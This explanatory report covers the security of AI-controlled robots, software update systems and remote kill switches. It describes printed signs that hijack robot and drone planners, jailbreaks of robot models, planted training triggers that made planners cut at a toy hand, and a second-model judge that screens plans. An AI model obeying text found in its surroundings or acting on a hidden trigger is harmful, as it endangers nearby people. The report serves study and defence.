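A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language is easier to use, but it may also follow instructions from the wrong source, such as words on a sign. Its AI model can also carry a harmful behaviour that someone planted during training. These weaknesses can remain even if the robot's maker has fixed every ordinary software flaw of the kind found in Unitree's machines. The public evidence for them comes from demonstrations, many of them in simulation.

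### How a request becomes a movement

A conventional factory arm runs a fixed program. Its camera may measure where a part is lying, but the measurement only changes a number in the program, such as how far the gripper moves. Text written on the part therefore cannot give the arm a different job.

An AI controller has no firm boundary between orders and observations. The owner's request and the camera picture may go into the same learned model, which has to distinguish instructions from words that are just part of the scene. The attack surface therefore includes anything the robot can read or hear, and an outsider may not need a password or a radio to attack it.

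In *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, DeGeurin (2026) describes how a kitchen robot handles a request to cut up an apple. A language model turns the request into short steps: find the apple, put it on the board, find the knife, pick it up and cut. Other software then turns each step into joint movements. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move it.

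This arrangement also means that a robot with a misled planner is still dexterous. The trained controller will pick up a knife equally well whether the plan is good or bad.

### What AI controllers can do in late 2026

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis let language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes, for a total of 100 scored attempts (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

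Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack across 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

An attacker who misled such a planner would still be limited by the robot's uneven abilities. The robot could probably walk somewhere it shouldn't, but it would fail at most sabotage that required dexterity. That protection will shrink as the models improve, and it is already weak for tasks that a robot does well.

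Google DeepMind's trial at Mercedes-Benz is closer to ordinary work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that turns images and language into movement. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, describes how a humanoid from Apptronik used the model on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the system succeeded 96% of the time.

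DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. If there were 25, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, but if there were 1,000, it would almost certainly be above 94%. Even so, AI controllers are clearly now used outside the laboratory.

### Orders from a sign

The robot dog described earlier, which raised its fists at a leaflet, had treated words around it as relevant to its own behaviour. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports more systematic tests of the same weakness. The researchers tried to mislead AI models that were driving a car, landing a drone in an emergency or searching for an object with a drone. They used simulators for the drones and photographs of real roads for the driving, and they also put printed signs in a university corridor where a small robot car was driving itself.

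The attack succeeded in up to 95.5% of attempts against drones tracking an object, 81.8% against driverless cars and 68.1% against landing drones. Misled models chose unsafe landing places or made decisions that would have caused a collision. The printed signs also overrode the small car's navigation in both good and bad light.

These are the best rates the team achieved, so a less careful attacker should expect lower ones. One of the two models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is old by late-2026 standards. Using photographs also makes the attack easier, because a moving car captures several images of a sign and usually has other sensors. The corridor test is better evidence that printed text can work physically, though a small car indoors is very different from a robotaxi.

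A malicious sign affects only the machines that pass it, so it is a poor way to attack a whole fleet at once, but it is hard to defend against. The team wants to explore ways for a robot to authenticate written instructions and check that they fit its mission. However, a driverless car has to obey some signs from strangers, such as a stop sign held up by a road worker, and these have no digital signature.

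Someone who is allowed to talk to a robot can also try to jailbreak it, which means getting its model to ignore its safety rules. In 2024 Penn Engineering reported a jailbreaking method that worked every time on three AI-controlled robot systems. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak test contains hundreds of attacks disguised as normal requests. According to 凤凰网, the company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. The 99.5% score is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz.

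A 0.5% failure rate may still be too high for a robot that takes requests from the public all day. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

$$1-0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse similar ones, which helps the defender, but an attacker can learn from each refusal.

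### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is an input that activates a harmful behaviour someone planted in a model during training. The model behaves normally until it receives that input. Researchers at Binghamton University in New York presented a demonstration of such an attack on robot planners at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can tamper with the training that adapts a general language model to a robot's job, but not with the robot or the general model itself. Across the seven models tested, the planners produced the harmful plan in 97% to 100% of cases when the attacker's trigger was present, and behaved safely more than 99% of the time when it was absent.

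The team then ran ordinary plans from five of the models in a simulated home, for tasks such as turning on a light or petting a cat. Average success ranged from 37% to 69% before the tampering and from 45% to 71% afterwards. The models were mediocre planners, but an owner who tested a tampered one on everyday chores would have had no reason to suspect it.

Finally, the researchers connected a tampered planner to a real arm on a mobile base. When they asked it to serve an apple, it cut at a toy hand with a toy knife. The arm carried out the harmful plan, though DeGeurin's headline about "slicing off fingers" makes the test sound more gruesome than it was. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, concluded that "you can't just blindly trust LLMs with robots".

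The attack is demanding because the attacker needs access to the training and, later, a way to get the trigger into a request. Access to the training is easiest to get if a robot maker buys training data or a finished adaptation from an outside supplier. The seven models were small, with at most about eight billion adjustable parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would behave.

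A hidden trigger could make a whole fleet fail from a single cause, since the maker could deliver the tampered model to every robot in a normal update. A scan for software flaws would probably miss it, because the harmful behaviour is in the model's learned parameters rather than in a faulty line of code.

### A second model as a judge

The same group designed a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model to check a robot's plan and halt it if a step looks malicious. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then goes through the plan step by step and records what has happened to each remaining object.

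The record matters because harmless-looking steps can add up to something dangerous. A robot might pour detergent into a glass, tidy up, and then empty the glass into a coffee maker. Someone who saw only the last step would think the robot was making coffee.

To test this, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and created harmful versions using 91 behaviours, from starting fires to throwing away valuables. They then tested how well six language models could spot the harmful plans. When the models read each plan in one go, the best caught 95.5% of the harmful ones and the worst only 50.7%. For every model, at least 90% of the plans it flagged were harmful.

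PROTEA's step-by-step method helped the three weaker judges but gave the three stronger ones many more false alarms.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, whole plan | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

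The stronger judges raised too many false alarms when they looked at single steps. They flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, or for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. All the judges had the most trouble with the loss of important items such as keys, wallets and phones, probably because throwing things away is a normal part of cleaning.

False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in a real home, where nearly every plan is harmless. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones, and that one plan in 10,000 is harmful. It would interrupt about 500 ordinary chores for each real attack it caught, and most owners would probably turn it off.

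Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA by inserting harmful steps into existing plans. They did not run it on the output of a tampered planner, so its success against hidden triggers is a reasonable inference but has not been shown. The defence also needs a judge that the attacker hasn't compromised. If one supplier adapted both the planner and the judge, the same bad training data might corrupt both.

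### Limits that the model cannot change

The main defence against a misled AI controller is an independent safety layer, which limits the robot's force, speed and working area whatever the model decides. It uses its own sensors to monitor the robot and slows or stops it if it exceeds a limit. If the model cannot change those limits, neither a sign nor a hidden trigger can raise them.

Speed limits are especially effective because the energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed:

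$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

An arm with 10 kg of moving mass carries 5 joules of kinetic energy at one metre per second, but only about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. The best evidence for a safety layer predates AI controllers. In Maggi and Pogliani's 2020 experiment, a properly configured safety system stopped the arm every time it received dangerous positions. The system worked regardless of why the positions were wrong, so it should work equally well when a misled model sends them.

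But a safety layer that measures only movement can't detect a harm that depends on what an object is. In Altaweel and colleagues' demonstration on a real arm, the robot put a container of medicine in the bin. An arm can do this slowly, gently and well inside its permitted area. It can also leave paper on a stove or put a metal fork in a microwave without exceeding any limit on force or speed. A hospital robot could deliver the wrong medicine at a safe walking pace.

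Physical limits also help less when the machine has to be fast or heavy to be useful. A car limited to walking pace would be safe but useless. A misled drone might land on a playground inside its permitted flying area, unless someone had excluded playgrounds.

Explicit rules can fill part of the gap, because software can check a plan against a list of forbidden actions before the robot starts. Altaweel and colleagues object that such rules require detailed knowledge of each setting and usually don't transfer to new ones. This objection is strong for a general household robot, since nobody can list everything that shouldn't go into a coffee maker. It is much weaker for a robot that only carries medicines between a pharmacy and six wards, where a rule that the drawer opens only at the right ward would prevent a lot of harm. A robot with a narrow job is therefore easier to protect than a general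 one, even if both use the same model.

### AI on the attacker's side

AI also helps people find ordinary flaws, including in robots that have no AI controller. The March 2026 study *Cybersecurity AI*, described earlier, reported that finding its 38 flaws in three consumer robots took about seven hours in total. It estimated that experts using traditional methods would have needed 33 hours, and that three AI agents running in parallel could finish in about three hours.

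The comparison is rough, and the study states that its times are not controlled measurements. The most direct check gave a less dramatic result. An outside team examined the exoskeleton without relying on the AI tool and obtained similar results in about five hours. The people guiding the AI agent also stepped in when its tests reached the makers' servers. Two of the 38 flaws were found only by reading the app's code, and nobody confirmed them with a working attack.

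The study argues that "anyone with access to state-of-the-art GenAI tools" can now do this work. It doesn't test that claim, because robot security specialists supervised the agent and no beginner tried it. Most of the researchers worked for or with Alias Robotics, which makes the AI tool and also sells a defence product for robots. The company therefore has an interest in both the study's claim about attacks and its call for AI-based robot defences. Even so, cutting the expert time needed to a quarter or a fifth would matter.

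The flaws were mostly basic. The lawnmower's maker had given its whole fleet the same login details, and the researchers could see 267 connected machines. A competent manufacturer could have removed many of these flaws before selling the robots, perhaps with the same AI tool. The researchers did not request CVE numbers for any of the 38 flaws because they think the CVE system does little to get flaws fixed. Official counts of robot flaws may therefore miss a growing share of those AI finds.

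In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It considered them faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. The worst flaws in the three consumer robots didn't call for a new kind of defence either. But much of good security practice is the maker's job. The owner of a robot lawnmower can put it on a separate home network, but can't change a login that the maker has built into the whole fleet.

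## How do remote updates fail, and how are they protected?

When a whole fleet has the same built-in flaw, usually only the maker can remove it, by sending new software to every robot. A bad update can reach every robot just as quickly as a good one. Engineers have good defences against outsiders sending forged software, but three recent failures happened in other ways. Attackers disabled satellite modems with ordinary management commands, hackers shut down a service that distributes drone software, and Jeep's maker sent customers a faulty update.

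### From the programmer to the robot

Suppose a maker wants to fix a bug in a delivery robot's brakes. Its programmers correct the source code, and a build server turns this into an image, a file that the robot's computer can run. Strict control of the build server keeps anyone from slipping extra code into the image. If that control fails, later checks won't catch the extra code, because they confirm only that the image came from the maker. *CHAINIAC*, by Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, proposed that independent parties repeat the build and confirm that the image matches the source code.

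The maker then signs the image. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key. Each robot holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. Extracting the public key from a robot is therefore useless to an attacker, unlike extracting Unitree's built-in Bluetooth keys. Signing protects against forged or altered images as long as no intruder can use the signing system. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2008 intrusion at Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux. The attacker got malicious software signed with the company's key, apparently without stealing the key.

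Next, the maker puts the image on download servers, which often belong to another company. Those servers can't change a signed image without the robots noticing, but someone who controls the connection can withhold it. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps telling a robot that nothing new is available, so that it keeps running software with a known flaw. Encrypting the download protects against another possible attack described by Uptane, a project that sets a standard for vehicle updates, in which attackers compare an old image with a new one to work out which flaw the maker has just fixed.

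The robot checks the update's signature, hash and length, and whether it is meant for the robot's hardware. It also refuses any version older than the one it has. This protects against a rollback attack, in which someone sends old software that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. An expiry date on the signed information limits a freeze attack, in which someone keeps newer updates from reaching the robot, because the robot can detect that its information is out of date.

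Before installing an update, the robot should be parked, have enough power, and keep its old software image in separate storage. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) points out that a computer with room for only one image can be left with nothing to run if an attacker sends it junk. A power cut during installation could have the same result. When the robot restarts, a small program called the bootloader checks the new image again before running it, which catches damage or tampering since the download.

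If the new software won't start, the bootloader goes back to the old version. This can conflict with the rule against old versions, so the robot has to accept its own backup while refusing old software from outside. A maker that wants to return its whole fleet to the old software can release it again under a higher version number.

An automatic return to the previous software also works only if the robot can detect that something is wrong. A robot that starts normally but begins braking late an hour afterwards will probably keep the new software.

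### Losing a key without losing the fleet

Samuel and colleagues found that none of the update systems they examined in use in 2010, including those of Firefox, Google and Ubuntu, required more than one key's signature on a file. Anyone who stole that key and could answer a computer's requests for updates could install malicious software on that computer. Their alternative, The Update Framework (TUF), grew out of the updater for the anonymity network Tor. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

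| Role | What its signature confirms | What a thief with only this role's keys could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys belong to each role | Install malicious software |
| Targets | Which files are genuine | Nothing immediately |
| Release (now called snapshot) | Which files belong together | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | Whether anything new has come out | Hide new updates until other signatures expire |

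The timestamp role has to sign something new every day or so, so its key is kept on a connected computer, where it is most likely to be stolen. TUF therefore gives this role very little power. The root role has the most power and signs rarely, so its keys can stay offline, for example in a safe.

Without the root keys, a thief needs the keys of all three other roles to send malicious software. But many organisations also automate the release role and keep its key on a server, so the targets keys may be the only serious obstacle. If the maker notices a theft from any of these three roles, it uses the root keys to sign a new list that leaves out the stolen keys, and the robots stop trusting the stolen keys.

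The root role can't be rescued this way, so TUF lets a maker require several root keys at once. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance per year of stealing any particular key. With a single root key, the maker has a 1% chance of losing control of its updates. If it has three root keys and the robots require signatures from any two, the chance falls to

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

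or about one in 3,400. The maker can also lose one key in a fire and still sign with the other two.

The 1% is only an illustration, since Samuel and colleagues warn that nobody can clearly quantify this risk. The calculation also assumes that the thefts are independent, but a small company may well keep all its keys on one laptop, where three keys are no safer than one. If a thief gets enough root keys, the maker can't reliably replace them through the same update system and may have to send someone to each robot.

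Expiry dates also involve a compromise. Samuel and colleagues recommend that the timestamp expire very quickly, perhaps after one or two days, but that the root information sometimes last several years. If the root information expired too soon, a robot stored for months would have trouble telling whether the information it received was current.

### Two signatures for a car

Kuppusamy and colleagues adapted TUF for cars because a car contains many small computers from different suppliers, and some aren't powerful enough to check every signature. An attacker can disable such a car without forging anything, by getting two of its computers to install genuine software versions that don't work together. Many robots have a similar mixture of computers for their motors, cameras and planning.

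Uptane splits control of updates between two servers. People control the image repository, which stores the software and changes fairly rarely. The other server, called the director, automatically looks up what each car has installed and signs instructions for that car. A computer that makes the full check installs an image only if the signed information from both servers matches, so an intruder who takes over only the director can't make that computer run malicious software.

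The 2016 analysis found that an intruder with the director's keys could still make cars fail by ordering combinations of genuine new versions that don't work together. Losing one key might therefore put a fleet out of service for a while, even if the intruder doesn't gain control of it. A car's weaker computers check only the director's signature and rely on its main computer for the other checks. An attacker who controlled both the director and the main computer could install anything on the weaker computers.

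Every computer also signs a report of what it has installed, so the director can detect if only part of an update arrived. Many car computers have no reliable clock, so they use an outside time server to check whether a signature has expired.

Uptane lists version 2.1.0 as the latest release of its standard. The standard is written for ground vehicles but suggests that drones and medical devices could use the same design. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024), a literature review, reports that adoption has grown since 2016. Researchers have tried to prove that the design works. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) describes a mathematical proof for version 2.0 and a separate check of the code that runs on the vehicle's side.

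Such proofs depend on which attacks the standard is meant to prevent. Version 2.1.0 assumes that an attacker won't control both servers. It explicitly excludes compromised build systems and malware inside trusted packages, so makers need other tools for those.

### Modems that obeyed the wrong people

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network that provides internet access across Europe. Viasat, the network's owner, reported in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) that the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device. They then reached the network's management system and sent legitimate commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect.

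Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had altered the modems' software or used its normal update process, so better protection for updates probably would not have helped. This matters for robots because a fleet server usually sends both updates and commands. If a maker requires two signatures for new software but lets anyone with one stolen login erase a robot's settings, attackers have an easier way to disable the fleet.

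A factory reset could restore a modem, but a modem that has lost its connection is hard to repair remotely. Some did recover through over-the-air updates, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March. The EU, the UK and the US blamed Russia for the attack. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, notes that Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations.

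The attack also affected machines unconnected to the war. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022) reported that Enercon, a German manufacturer, had lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating power in automatic mode. According to Enercon's statement, which evwind.es published, grid operators could still limit the turbines' output. But when a turbine developed a fault, Enercon had to send a team to reset it.

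Enercon had reconnected just over half of the turbines by 22 March, when 618 wind farms were still cut off. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022) reports that more than 95% had been reconnected by 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack. Many wind farms had no backup connection, so Enercon replaced modems or switched sites to mobile networks.

Turbines can tolerate losing their remote connection well because they stay in one place and can regulate themselves. A delivery robot that lost contact with its server halfway across a road would be a more urgent problem.

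### A drone service switches itself off

In early July 2025 hackers broke into servers that distribute "1001", modified software for DJI drones that Russian volunteers developed for the war in Ukraine. It removes DJI's flight limits and makes the drones more resistant to false position signals. Service centres install it from special laptops rather than over the air, and the laptops get new versions from the developers' servers.

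The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reported that the intruders displayed false messages on these laptops and then disabled the system. The developers said that the drone software was intact. According to Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, they later checked the software installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. Only the developers could check this, and they had good reason to want their users to keep flying.

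Drones that already had the software could still fly, but the outage held up new ones because the developers told hundreds of service centres to stop using the laptops until further notice. Shakirov estimated from the developers' figures that the centres had been modifying 500 to 560 drones a day, so a ten-day stop would have delayed more than 5,000. Other experts doubted those figures, though Shakirov thought them plausible. The Record later described the outage as brief. Nobody had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote, but he suggested that Ukrainian intelligence was behind it, which was a reasonable guess.

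The intruders could interrupt the work without altering any drone software, because the developers couldn't immediately rule out that they had. Signing the files with a key kept off the servers would have made tampering easier to rule out. Service centres could then have checked each file themselves, although they would still have needed a safe place to download it from.

### The Jeep update that nobody attacked

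On 10 October 2025, Jeep's maker, FCA US, sent an over-the-air update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* describes owners who lost power while driving and others whose cars stopped working and needed a tow.

According to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the updated communications unit might not exchange complete messages with the computer that controls the hybrid drive. That computer could then reset, and the car could lose power without warning. The filing covers 24,238 vehicles in the United States, and Guide Auto's *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025) lists another 1,707 in Canada.

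FCA US opened its investigation on Tuesday 14 October. The same day NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, called to report more than 200 complaints. As of 15 October the company knew of no accidents or injuries. It decided on 16 October that the cars had a safety defect and filed the recall a day later. By then it had stopped the power losses by changing a setting on its servers, though it was still working on the final repair. The server change was far quicker than sending memory sticks by post, as the company had done for its 2015 Jeep recall, but the fault had also spread over the air.

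A signature check could not have stopped this update, because it came from the maker. An automatic return to the old version might not have helped either, since the cars apparently started normally and failed later on the road.

### A hundred robots first

The usual protection against such faults is a staged release, in which the maker updates a few machines, waits, and continues only if they work properly. Suppose it sends an update to 100 of its 10,000 robots, then to another 1,000, then to the remaining 8,900. If a fault appears after the first wave, it will have reached 100 robots, and if it appears after the second, 1,100, instead of the 10,000 it would reach without stages.

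A fault has to be fairly common to show up in the first wave. If each updated robot has a 3% chance of failing during the wait, the chance that at least one of the 100 fails is about 95%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is only about 10%. Even with the 1,000 robots of the second wave, the maker would have about a one in three chance of missing the rarer fault.

A staged release also depends on someone noticing the failure. By 14 October, NHTSA had received about 200 complaints, fewer than one for every hundred affected Jeeps in the United States. If FCA US had started with 1% of those cars, about 240, NHTSA might have received only two complaints, which would have been easy to dismiss. A staged release therefore works much better if the machines automatically report unexpected resets.

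Waiting is risky when the update repairs a flaw that attackers could use. Suppose the maker waits two days after each of the first two waves. This leaves 9,900 robots unrepaired for two days and 8,900 for another two. Let $a$ be the small daily chance that an attacker disables every unrepaired robot, and $b$ the chance that the update itself disables every robot that receives it. On average, the delay costs

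$$a \times (2 \times 9900 + 2 \times 8900) = 37{,}600a$$

robots. If a bad update always shows in the first wave, the stages save an average of $9900b$ robots. They are worthwhile as long as $a$ is less than about 0.26 times $b$. If one update in a hundred is bad, that means an attack risk below about 0.26% a day.

A flaw known only to the maker and one discreet researcher is probably below that limit, while one that criminals are already using is surely above it. The first wave of updates can also raise the risk, because attackers can compare the new image with the old one to find the flaw.

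Shortening the waits between stages is often better than sending an update to every robot at once. Cutting each wait from two days to four hours raises the acceptable risk twelvefold, to about 3% a day. Four hours is enough to catch a robot that won't start, though perhaps not one that fails only in the rain. The maker may also be able to have an attack blocked elsewhere while it tests the repair, as happened in 2015 when the mobile carrier Sprint blocked the Jeep attack on its network.

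The calculation counts a robot disabled by an attacker the same as one disabled by a bug. If the attacker could make robots hurt people, the maker should accept a greater risk of a faulty update in order to patch the robots sooner.

### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation 156, the companion to Regulation 155, works in much the same way, but the maker's certificate covers its software update management system. The maker must have procedures to identify which vehicles an update is for, check that it is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects safety or anything the authorities have approved. If an update changes something approved, the maker may need a new or extended approval before sending it out.

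The regulation also requires the vehicle to protect updates against tampering and to have enough power to finish an over-the-air update. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. The maker must tell the user about the update, and must prevent driving during installation if that would be unsafe.

These rules match the steps of a well-designed update fairly closely, but they probably wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone caught the Jeep fault. The regulation doesn't apply in the United States, and the fault appeared after installation, when the protections for a failed update no longer help. A thorough compatibility check might have found it, but authorities mainly approve a maker's procedures rather than test each update. The regulation also doesn't require a staged release.

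Like Regulation 155, it doesn't cover warehouse robots or delivery drones, but the EU is introducing a separate requirement that makers of connected products supply security updates.

### Is a new AI model checked as strictly as new code?

A robot can check the origin of a new AI model as strictly as it checks the origin of new code, because a signature works on any file, whether it contains program instructions or billions of learned numbers. Regulation 156 defines software as digital data and instructions, so a new model for a car should count as an update too.

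Checking what the model will do is much harder. An engineer can compare two versions of a program and see that only the braking code has changed, but two versions of a model may differ in nearly every number. Training that improves a model at one task can also make it worse at another. Nikitin and colleagues propose having outsiders repeat the build, but this is less practical for a model because they would need the training data and a lot of computing power, and might still not get an identical model.

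Makers therefore rely mostly on testing behaviour, which can miss a hidden trigger like those described earlier. A staged release wouldn't reveal one either, unless somebody happened to activate it during the first wave. An accidental error that appears only in rare situations could also go unnoticed, because 100 robots may not encounter such a situation in two days.

A maker could reasonably treat each new model as a change to the whole robot, even if no code has changed. It could repeat all its safety tests, keep the old model on board, and wait longer between rollout waves than it would for a small code fix. No model update should be able to alter the independent safety layer.

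Some AI controllers run partly on a server, so the robots' maker or its AI supplier can replace the model without sending the robots anything. The robots then have no new file to check and no old version to return to, and the whole fleet may start to behave differently on the same day. The maker can still test the new model and switch over a few robots at a time, but it has to build those precautions into its servers.

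## Can a kill switch be made secure?

A kill switch is a remote command that halts or disables one machine or a whole fleet. Manufacturers can make it much harder to misuse, but most of the protections also make it more likely to fail in a real emergency. How much protection is worthwhile depends on whether a missed stop or an unnecessary one would be worse. A kill switch can't replace the emergency stop on the machine itself, which works without a network.

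### The red button

The main international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that is meant to prevent or reduce a danger to people, the machine or the work in progress, and that starts with "a single human action". It must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not set it moving again.

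Under the standard, nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the button. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine has no time to wonder whether a sudden stop will cause other damage. Designers therefore have to work out in advance how the machine can stop without creating a new danger. Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, says the button must be red on a yellow background so that people recognise it instantly.

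IEC 60204-1, a companion standard on machines' electrical equipment, defines three categories of stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine immediately cuts the power to its motors. In category 1, it brakes under power and cuts the power once it has stopped. In category 2, it brakes in the same way but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a motor that still has power could start again.

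A kill switch works under different conditions from an emergency stop. The sender may be hundreds of miles away with no view of the machine, and the command may have to pass through a server and a mobile network, so a kill switch can't work at all times, as an emergency stop must. The sender also has to think about the consequences, since halting 500 cars at once could trap an ambulance. Anyone within reach can press an emergency stop button, which is acceptable because a prankster stops only one machine and people nearby can see who did it. If anyone on the internet could use a kill switch, extortionists could threaten to halt a whole fleet.

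### When cutting the power is dangerous

Cutting the power works well for a factory arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes typically clamp when the current stops and hold the arm in place. Even in a factory, some parts may need to stay on. ISO gives the example of magnetic chucks, which might release the workpiece they hold if they lose power.

A walking humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it will probably fall over if it loses power. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases

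$$E = mgh = 60 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 \approx 470 \text{ joules}$$

This is more than 90 times the 5 joules of kinetic energy in a 10 kg arm moving at one metre per second. Stopping the robot would put a small child standing next to it in more danger than most of what the robot was doing before.

If a kill switch stopped the motors of a 1 kg drone hovering at 50 metres, the fall would release about 490 joules of energy. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres every second, and if it lost power it might coast to a halt in a lane with lorries behind it.

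A category 1 stop is usually better for these machines. The humanoid crouches, the drone lands or the car pulls onto the hard shoulder before the power goes off. But this takes longer, and it relies on the machine's sensors and software, which an intruder with root access could interfere with. Designers may still want a way to cut a humanoid's power at once, for the rare case in which a fall is less dangerous than what the robot is doing.

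### Missed stops and false stops

A kill switch can fail in two ways. In a missed stop, someone needs to halt the machines and can't. In a false stop, an unauthorized person halts them, or an authorized one does so by mistake. Extra checks on who is sending the command reduce false stops but usually cause more missed ones.

Suppose two officials must both approve a fleet-wide stop, and each is reachable 95% of the time. The chance that both are reachable is

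$$0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025$$

or about 90%. The chance of a missed stop has almost doubled, from 5% to nearly 10%. In return, an attacker now has to obtain both approvals. If each official's login has a 1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, the yearly chance of misuse drops from 1% to 0.01%.

| Who must approve | Chance that a necessary stop goes out | Yearly chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
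| One official | 95% | 1% |
| Both of two | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| Either of two | 99.75% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |

Requiring any two of three officials to approve a shutdown looks best overall, much as it does with the root keys that protect software updates. Compared with relying on a single official, it better prevents misuse and makes it more likely that the switch can be used when needed, though a third person has to be on call.

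These figures assume that the officials' failures are independent, which is doubtful in an emergency. If four of the five percentage points came from network outages that cut off all the officials at once, any two of three would be reachable only about 96% of the time, and the third official would add very little. Misuse isn't independent either, because a convincing fake emergency could fool both officials, and the second may trust the first without checking.

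The value of a second approval also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a real emergency comes once every ten years, requiring approval from two officials instead of one adds 0.00475 missed stops a year and prevents 0.0099 false ones. The second approval reduces total harm if a false stop does more than about half as much harm as a missed one. On a railway, a false stop does far less harm than that, because it usually causes a delay, while a missed stop can cause a collision.

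### Trains that anyone could stop

Polish railways have a radio signal called radio-stop that triggers trains' emergency brakes. Much like a kill switch, it can halt several trains from a distance. On the night of Friday 25 August 2023, somebody sent it without authorisation in north-western Poland and delayed more than 20 services. Notes from Poland (2023) reported more false signals around the country that weekend, and some railway radios also played the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin.

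Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions. False signals stopped another 25 passenger trains the following Tuesday, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, in the eastern city of Białystok over three of the signals. A deputy interior minister saw the signals as an attempt to destabilise Poland before an election. The security website Niebezpiecznik replied that they were probably pranks and certainly not cyberattacks, because the signal had no encryption or authentication and so required no hacking. That describes the method fairly, but strangers still halted trains, and a system that accepts a stop command from anyone has a security weakness, whether or not its abuse counts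 as a cyberattack.

Leaving out authentication may have been sensible when the system was new. A driver who sees a blocked track needs every nearby train to stop at once, including other companies' trains, and a login could prevent that. Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the rail network, told Radio Kraków that after a false signal the dispatcher and driver check with each other and the train moves off within minutes, with no effect on safety.

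Poland's internal security agency, ABW, viewed a later case more seriously. It announced the arrest in Wrocław of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year, and said he had risked a major disaster (ABW, 2025). Repeated false alarms could also lead drivers to doubt real ones and eventually fail to stop when they should.

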